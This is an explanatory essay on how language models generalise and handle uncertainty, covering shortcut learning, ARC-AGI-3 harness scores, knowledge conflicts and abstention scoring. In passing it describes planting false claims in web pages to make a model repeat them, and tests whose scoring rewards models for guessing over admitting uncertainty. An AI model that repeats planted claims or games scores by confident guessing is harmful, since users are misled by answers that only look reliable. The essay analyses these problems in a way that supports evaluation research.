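A model can learn a wrong rule by picking up a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from different hospitals. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by using the hospital to predict pneumonia. Its performance dropped on images from a third hospital.

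Language tasks have similar shortcuts. In a common test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, so a model can learn to check for shared words. It will then accept that "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer".

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a standard test often can't reveal which rule a model has learned. They call this underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently in use. One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In the simplest model of one, each infected person infects β others a day at the start and recovers at a rate of γ a day. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − γ, so early case counts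 reveal only that difference. The peak depends on the ratio R = β/γ:

$$\text{share infected at the peak}=1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R}$$

Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 a day. If β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, R is 2 and about 15% of people are infected at the peak. If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, infections grow at the same rate, but R is 1.25 and the peak is about 2%. Nobody could distinguish these epidemics using case counts from the first weeks, even if the counts were perfectly accurate.

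D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Image classifiers that scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs differed much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the sentence task. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy on pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer ranged from 0% to 66%.

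In both experiments, the useful information was available to people, who know that if one person visits another, the second hasn't necessarily visited the first. The training examples didn't require the network to use that information. Developers can fix a shortcut by adding examples in which it fails, but they have to think of the shortcut first.

### Answers pulled towards common patterns

A language model can also make more mistakes in applying a rule when the correct answer is unusual text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

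Bayes' rule gives a simple account of this. The odds between two candidate answers are

$$\frac{P(a_1\mid\text{prompt})}{P(a_2\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{P(\text{prompt}\mid a_1)}{P(\text{prompt}\mid a_2)}\times\frac{P(a_1)}{P(a_2)}$$

Suppose a network's imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a more common one by 50 to 1, but the common sentence is 1,000 times as likely in ordinary text. The odds are then 20 to 1 for the wrong sentence. If the network decodes more carefully and favours the right sentence by 10,000 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 for the right one. Better reasoning should therefore reduce the bias towards common text but not eliminate it.

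That is roughly what happened with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason before it answers. McCoy and colleagues gave it the same cipher task, and it scored 92% on the most likely sentences and 47% on the least likely. Both scores were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was still large.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) altered one assumption in each of 11 kinds of familiar task. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 14 + 17 is 32, and to answer questions about chess positions in which knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4 and other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. They also checked that the models could state the altered rule, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain most of the drop.

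A drop in accuracy on sums in base 9 shows that a model's accuracy on the familiar version overstates how well it can apply the general method. It doesn't prove that the model has only memorised answers, because people would also do worse in base 9, at least without practice. These scores come from 2023 models, and a model that works through such sums column by column should have much less trouble with them.

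Models from 2026 can still fall back on familiar patterns when a task is new. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined 160 runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on unfamiliar video games, where both models scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models sometimes treated a new game as if it were Tetris, Breakout or another well-known game.

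### A controlled test of step-by-step reasoning

Developers hoped that writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, would let models combine familiar steps to solve unfamiliar problems. This is hard to check in a commercial model because outsiders can't see its training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating their own training text and using it to train small models from scratch.

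The researchers trained models to transform strings of letters. One operation moves each letter along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 places turns ABCD into NOPQ. Another reorders the letters, so ABCD might become BCDA. Each problem names two operations, and the model writes out the intermediate string before the answer. The researchers then changed the task, length or format of the problems.

For the change of task, the models were trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth, one alphabet shift followed by another. Each operation had appeared many times in the training data. The models got the whole solution right 100% of the time on the pairs from training, but 0.01% of the time on the missing pair.

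Changes in length had a similar effect. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to match the length seen in training. They also failed when a problem had one step or three instead of two. Small changes to the format, such as extra symbols in the prompt, lowered accuracy too, especially when they affected the letters or the names of the operations.

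A model might write out a valid sequence of steps from its training data and then give a wrong answer. It might also reach the right answer through the wrong steps, which can happen because the two operations give the same result in either order. A fluent explanation was therefore poor evidence that the model had followed the rule.

The experiment clearly shows how several rules can fit the same data. The three training pairs fit both a general rule, "carry out the operations named", and a separate procedure for each pair. Only the general rule extends to the fourth pair, and nothing in the training data favoured it. Further training on a very small number of examples of the missing kind quickly restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were extending their training distribution a little at a time, not learning to reason in general.

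The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in a reply the same month that these models were tiny and had been trained only on letter puzzles. He added that the kind of reasoning seen in chatbots probably depends on language, which the puzzles don't involve. A large model has been trained on thousands of tasks that can be solved by carrying out named steps in a new order, so its training favors the general rule. The researchers found similar failures across several model sizes, but even their largest model was far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and none had broad pretraining.

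The result shows that writing out steps is not enough by itself to make a model generalise. Finding out whether large models generalise because of their broad training would require a test on large models.

### New games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is the strongest evidence that models can fail on tasks unlike their training data. It consists of turn-based games on a grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting. People can solve all of the games.

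The score measures how efficiently a model learns each game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the formula squares the ratio:

$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2$$

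If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% on the level and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A model could therefore finish every level but score only 30% because it took about 1.8 times the baseline number of actions. Later levels count for more. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize has since raised that cap to 115%, so finishing one level in very few actions can partly make up for taking too many on another.

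At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision of the paper gave a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one way of connecting the model to the games and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The connecting software is called a harness. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model writes notes and carries forward only those notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

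The two harnesses are easy to confuse. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations made a large difference to its score.

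Later models show the same gap. The Standard scores for the last three models below come from a news report by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize lists the higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that harness is clearly not the Standard one.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
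| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

It is debatable which score better describes a model. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. But a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses its earlier thoughts unless it wrote them down. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that it is fair to use general settings that are available to all of a provider's customers, but unfair to use software built for the test.

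Neither harness contains any information about the games, so most of the difference between the two scores must come from memory. ARC Prize also ran Astra with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", and it scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Keeping track of what it had already worked out was a bigger obstacle for Astra than the unfamiliar games.

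Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the baseline. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison counts only moves in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

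Astra's notes suggest that it did this by turning each game into a compact set of rules, positions and planned moves, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. ARC Prize found that once a leading model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally finished in about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even on games the models eventually solved.

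This is consistent with the argument about equally good rules, because the games supply the missing information. A player who can't tell which of eight rules applies can try a move that gives one result under four of them and another under the rest. Three well-chosen moves leave only one rule. The scores do contradict the claim that models can't find and use a rule that their training data didn't contain.

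### General skill or a wider training distribution?

Astra's training data may have contained many similar games, and nobody outside OpenAI can check because the data are vast and secret. Whether a task is "out of distribution" depends on how it compares with the training data, so an outsider who has seen only the task can't establish that it is.

ARC Prize keeps some games hidden to prevent models from memorising them, and argued when announcing its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 that this makes memorisation impossible. The scores above come from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, though the games do pass through the companies' servers during a test. Models therefore probably hadn't memorised those particular games, but a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same style, which has been public since a preview in the summer of 2025.

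There is good evidence that this happened with the earlier puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a puzzle as a grid of digits and reasoned about it using the colour ARC assigns to each digit, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. The report concludes that AI reasoning was still limited by what the training data covered. Similarly, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, notes that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

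Help that is specific to one game doesn't transfer. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Broader practice might transfer much better. A model that has played ten thousand varied games may have learned how to test a hypothesis about controls, which would help even in games unlike any of those. General skill and a wider training distribution can therefore both explain success on a new game, and a user mainly needs to know how far the skill extends.

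A model's score can drop sharply when the task format changes. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games. The harness explains part of the drop, but even tripling the ARC-AGI-3 score would leave it far below 92.5%. The model's skill at finding rules from examples did not fully carry over to finding rules by acting.

Two models can also score similarly on one format and very differently on another. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and at 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.44% and 2.55%. They may have used different harnesses, but the difference is about twice the gap between Astra's two scores. The 100 copies of BERT showed a similar pattern, but Sonnet and Inkling come from different developers and have different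 training data.

Such comparisons lose their value as developers train for the new format. The fairest test of general skill is a model's first attempt at an unannounced kind of task, so ARC-AGI-3 was most informative in March, when models scored below 1%. But practice by one company can't explain all the later progress. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the open competition, whose winning programs anyone can run offline, with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, an early version of the Tufa Labs entry used a small open model that writes and runs Python code to play.

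ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that the model builds explicit descriptions of a game's rules. He thinks the key question is how robust that ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks and better results where a model can verify its answers.

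That expectation fits the argument about rules. A model that writes software can run it, see the error message and rule out a wrong idea, much as it can in a game. But a model that reads 3/5 on an old invoice can't test whether it means March 5 or May 3, so it needs another date from the same sender or somebody to ask.

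## What does a model do when its sources disagree?

A second date from the same sender can settle what 3/5 means, but further evidence can also contradict what a model already has, which is called a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a 2024 survey's division of these conflicts into three kinds. The disaster with two reported death tolls can illustrate each one. First, the training text may contain both 41 and 58, so the conflict is within the model's parametric knowledge. Second, a user may paste in a report that gives 58 when the model would have answered 41 from its weights. Third, a search may return two pages, one with each figure.

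Most research concerns conflicts that involve a supplied document. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of conflicts inside the training data. These conflicts are harder to deal with because the model no longer has the original documents to compare when it answers a question.

### What training makes of contradictory statements

Suppose that a share p of the training sentences that continue a certain prompt give 41, and the rest give 58. If the model gives 41 a probability of q, its average cross-entropy loss on these sentences is

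$$\mathcal L(q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope is zero at q = p. So if 300 articles repeat an agency's figure of 41 and 100 repeat a hospital's figure of 58, the loss is lowest when the model gives 41 a probability of 75%, regardless of whether the agency or the hospital counted more carefully.

The value of p can depend on how the prompt is worded. Sentences that begin "the official toll was" may continue with 41 in 90% of cases, while those that begin "hospital staff counted" may do so in only 20%. A base model would learn both frequencies, so its answer would change with the wording of the question. A chatbot that always picks the most probable answer would say 41 every time even if its probability were only 75%, so it would never give the minority figure.

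A source's reliability can still affect a model indirectly. Newspapers print corrections, and a model can learn from other text which kinds of source people trust. Post-training can also reward accurate answers. But a rare fact may appear in only a few documents, which leaves the model few such signals to learn from.

### Rare facts with two reported answers

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models can recall both sides of such disagreements. They used web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, because these contain many rarely mentioned facts. A language model compared documents that shared a topic or a name and marked pairs that gave incompatible values for the same thing. For example, one page gave Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gave 27 August.

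GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these conflicts. Half named the subject and half described it through clues. A web-searching program then looked for independent, authoritative support for each answer, and human reviewers checked the results. That left 1,094 questions from only about 400 separate disagreements.

The researchers gave the questions to 32 models in a closed-book test and instructed each model to state every value it recalled if reputable sources disagreed. A response with no wrong answers counted as complete recall if it contained all the verified answers, and as partial recall if it contained only some of them. Any other response counted as a failure.

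| Model | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.38% | 45.25% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.37% | 47.44% | 2.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18% | 47.17% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |

The three strongest models almost always recalled at least one of the two answers, but they gave both only about half the time. An ordinary test with a single accepted answer would not show this. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model missed both answers far less often, but most of the improvement came from cases where it recalled only one.

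Reasoning before answering raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. For example, the 4B Qwen3.5 model gave both reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only one and added that no reputable source reported another.

Frequency seems to matter much as the formula suggests. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in their web collection supported each answer. Models failed less often but gave more partial answers when more documents supported the more common answer. Complete recall was about 15 points higher when support for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale. These results are correlations, and the collection is a stand-in for training data that most developers keep secret.

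Partial recall isn't always a fault, because a "verified" answer here is one that a reputable source reported, and it may still be wrong. An early report of a 2012 vote in New Zealand's parliament gave 78 votes in favour, and a later one gave 80. Pan and colleagues call the later figure a correction, yet a model that gives only that figure gets partial credit. A model may also store both answers and leave out the one it rates as less likely. The 52% score therefore measures how often a model reports a disagreement and probably understates how often it stores one.

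### What a perfect reasoner could do

When two sources conflict, we can calculate the Bayes error, the error rate that even a perfect reasoner can't avoid. Suppose we want to know whether the disaster killed more than 50 people, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The agency is right about such questions 80% of the time and the hospital 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The agency's figure implies no and the hospital's implies yes.

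The agency is right and the hospital wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The reverse has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Given that they disagree,

$$P(\text{agency right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{0.24}{0.24+0.14}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 63\%$$

When the two sources disagree, the best a reasoner can do is side with the agency, and it will still be wrong 37% of the time. Its overall error rate is 20%, no better than using the agency alone. The hospital's count is still useful because it shows which answers to doubt. When the two agree, the error rate is about 10%.

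More evidence can lower the 37% error rate on the disputed cases. Suppose a burial register is right 95% of the time, independently of the other two sources. It would outweigh both, so the reasoner should follow it and would then be wrong in 5% of those cases.

Each independent source multiplies the odds of its answer by its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. This factor is 4 for the agency and 7/3 for the hospital, so the odds favour the agency by 12 to 7. If a second hospital, also right 70% of the time, makes its own count and agrees with the first, the hospitals' combined factor is (7/3)², or about 5.4. The hospitals are then more likely to be right than the agency, with a probability of 58%.

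If the second hospital copied the first one's figure, its report adds no evidence, and the agency is still right with probability 63%. Now suppose nine news sites repeat the hospital's figure. A reasoner who treats all ten reports as independent gets odds of about 1,200 to 1 in favour of the hospital, but the correct odds are still 12 to 7 in favour of the agency. Copies cause the same problem in training data, where each one raises the share p of an answer.

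### Repeated text and trusted sources

Models are bad at discounting copied claims. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and products, so the models could not rely on stored facts. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to made-up sources.

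The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then gave the models a government table once and a conflicting table from a social media user twice, under the same username, in a single prompt. All 13 models now favoured the social media user, and the preference measure moved by 30 points on average.

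Attributing the two identical tables to two different users produced a change of 34 points, hardly more than plain repetition did. But when a single table named both users in its heading, the average change was only 6 points, and the models kept to the government's answer. The models mostly responded to how often the text appeared, whereas a perfect reasoner would ignore the repeated table and give weight to a second independent source.

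Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The test allowed no step-by-step reasoning and used models of at most 72 billion parameters, so larger models that reason first may do better.

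### When a document contradicts the model

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how 31 models respond when a statement in the prompt contradicts their parametric knowledge. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, though model families differed widely. Post-training had no consistent effect. Across six types of fact, it made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 about 21 points more likely to give the memorised answer and the Qwen3 models about 13 points less likely.

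The wording of the question mattered more than either. Replacing the question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change how often a model used its memorised answer by up to 95 points (the paper's abstract gives 80). In Pythia 2.8B, inserting an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%, but similar text lowered it in several other models. So a single test prompt can't establish whether a model tends to follow documents over its memorised answers.

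A document can also be out of date when the model is not. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage. The answers to about 450 of the questions can change over time. The researchers searched the web for current answers in July 2025 and put the questions to eight models from 2023 and 2024, with and without the old passages.

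The measure is the share of responses that match the current answer minus the share that match BoolQ's original answer. A negative score means the model agrees more often with the original answers.

| Model | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | +4.9 | −15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 | −14.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.7 | −12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |

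The passage shifted seven of the eight models towards the old answers, all except Llama 2. On a yes-or-no question whose answer has changed, a response that switches from the current answer to the old one counts twice, because it lowers the share of current answers and raises the share of old ones. GPT-4o mini's drop of 19 points therefore means about 10% of its responses switched to an old answer, after subtracting any that switched the other way.

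These were small models, and a manual check found about 10% of the web-search answers inaccurate. BoolQ is also a reading test, and the prompt gave no date for the passage, so a model that answered from the passage was arguably doing the task correctly.

### When documents contradict each other

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting documents. In some sets, each statement had a date, and the model had to pick the one that answered a question about a particular time. Others contained false evidence that GPT-5 had written in the style of a research abstract, with invented findings and citations. A third group added misleading statements to multi-step logic problems.

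GPT-5 scored highest on the dated statements (68.0% correct) and the false evidence (61.5%). No model solved more than 44.3% of the logic problems. Some errors on the false evidence may be unavoidable, since a well-written forgery can look just like the real abstract. The dated statements don't have this problem, because the prompt included the dates.

Other sets had no single right answer, and the models had to summarise all the documents fairly. The researchers estimated each document's influence by how much its presence raised the probability of the summary. When the documents described different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries. An equal share would have been about a third, since each set had about three documents. The larger models also favoured the first document. In ConflictBank, a 2024 test that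 *MillStone* (2025) summarises, larger models favoured later evidence, so the direction of this bias depends on the models and the test.

Invented conflicts may differ from the ones people meet in practice. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used 458 questions with real Google results, about nine per question. Two annotators labelled how the results for each question related to one another, and a third reviewed the labels. For each label, the researchers specified how a good response should treat the results.

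| How the results relate | Questions | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Give the answer without hedging |
| They give different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Describe the dispute neutrally |
| Some are outdated | 62 | Prefer the newest information |
| Some are false | 5 | Ignore the false sources |

The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches.

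With a plain prompt, models responded in the expected way 59–68% of the time. They did better on content, including the right answer in 87–92% of responses when a question had only one. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering did worst on disputes, where only 36% of its responses described the disagreement neutrally and the rest gave or favoured one side. When the results agreed or some were merely outdated, it often hedged unnecessarily.

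Telling the models which type of conflict they faced raised the scores to 88–91%, so they could mostly write the right kind of response once they knew the type. They had trouble identifying it themselves. The best model did so correctly 65% of the time.

### Should the model follow the document?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) describes two opposed aims in earlier work, which are to make models rely only on the supplied text and to make them treat that text as possibly misleading. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* that a model should detect the conflict, point to the passages that cause it and give a separate answer for each side.

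The best argument for following the document is that facts change. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common reason that documents contradict what a model learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. A model trained before the match should accept this, or it will give the outdated answer that Argentina are the champions. A user may also supply a private document, such as a company's holiday policy, that was never in the training data.

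But someone can also plant a false statement in a web page to make a model repeat it. A model that accepts the news about Spain because it always trusts what it reads will also accept a planted claim that London is the capital of Poland.

Suppose half of all conflicts involve facts that have changed, and the document is right in 95% of them. The other half involve planted falsehoods, and the document is right in 10% of them. In every conflict, the document and the model give different answers, and exactly one of the two answers is right. Always following the document gives an error rate of 47.5%, and always following the model's own knowledge gives 52.5%. A model that could tell the two situations apart would follow the document when facts have changed and its own knowledge when falsehoods have been planted, for an error rate of 7.5%.

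Reporting both answers avoids asserting a false one but leaves the choice to the user. That is reasonable for the death toll, especially if the model adds that the agency is somewhat more likely to be right. For the capital of Poland, reporting both would present an obvious falsehood as a serious possibility. Cattan and colleagues' table is also evidence against a single rule, since each relation between the results calls for a different response.

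Dates often show that sources don't really conflict. A page from March that names one minister and a page from June that names her successor can both be right. But the newest document isn't always the best, as with the Bangladeshi customs rules. A page republished yesterday may repeat a death toll from the first night of a disaster. The relevant date is the one a statement applies to, which can be much earlier than the date on the page.

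Provenance, or where a statement came from, helps a model judge how reliable a source is, but no ranking of sources works for every question. Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. The models in their study, by contrast, generally ranked newspapers above individuals.

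Knowing where a figure came from can also expose copies. If ten pages report 58 deaths and all credit the same hospital, a model should count them as one source. Many web pages don't credit anyone, and ten matching figures from such pages could be separate counts or copies of one.

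## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A model may find the same death toll on ten web pages, none of which credits a source. It can repeat the figure, repeat it with a warning, or answer "I don't know", which is called abstention. Abstention prevents some wrong answers but adds no knowledge. It usually withholds some right answers too, because models can't identify their own errors exactly.

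### What a model gives up by abstaining

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 96% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 60% chance on each of 30 and a 10% chance on each of the other 20. The table shows the expected results of three rules for when to answer.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Answer if more than 50% likely to be right | 66 | 14 | 20 |
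| Answer if more than 75% likely to be right | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Moving to the 50% rule avoids 18 wrong answers and loses only 2 right ones. Raising the threshold to 75% avoids another 12 wrong answers but loses 18 right ones. That trade would be bad in a pub quiz but perhaps good for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer can cause harm.

These gains depend on the model's ability to distinguish the three groups. If it abstained on a random half of the questions, it would get 34 right and 16 wrong, the same 68% accuracy as before.

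### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing some hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, which favours models that guess.

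OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini for accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining on average only if

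$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t reduces this to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for the middle case, which would put the target at two-thirds.) The invented model above would get these scores:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer everything | Answer above 50% | Answer above 75% |
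|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 66 | 48 |
| 1 | 36 | 52 | 46 |
| 3 | −28 | 24 | 42 |
| 9 | −220 | −60 | 30 |

Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt, in the tests that developers already compete on. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores highest when the penalty is high, and one that guesses more scores highest when it is low. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adjust to each case and score highest in all of them.

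In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison tested a somewhat different method.

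Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right. Stating a target gives developers a reason to improve a model's judgement of its own answers, but doesn't by itself make that judgement accurate.

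### A test that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, used 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and a filter removed those that leading models found too easy. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). With N as the total number of questions, the three measures are

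$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{index}=100\,\frac{c-i}{N}$$

The index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which means they gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all the questions. Only three of the 36 models had an index above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

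In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, the highest accuracy by September 2026 was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. Its index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43, so it answered 24% of the questions wrongly. It abstained on the other 9% or got them partly right. Of the 33% it did not get fully right, it therefore answered about 73% (24/33) wrongly, which is its hallucination rate.

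Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the index in 2025 with an accuracy of 36%, had a hallucination rate of just under half and gave wrong answers to about 31% of all the questions. Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate but makes fewer errors, because the rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and Fable 5.1 failed on far fewer. A model with very little knowledge can also have a low rate. The lowest in September 2026 was 1%, for a model with one billion parameters, and a program that always outputs "I don't know" would score 0%.

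Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original set in October 2026 and allows a comparison between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which abstains far more. The table's figures for wrong answers, and all of Gemini's figures except its hallucination rate, were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
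| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

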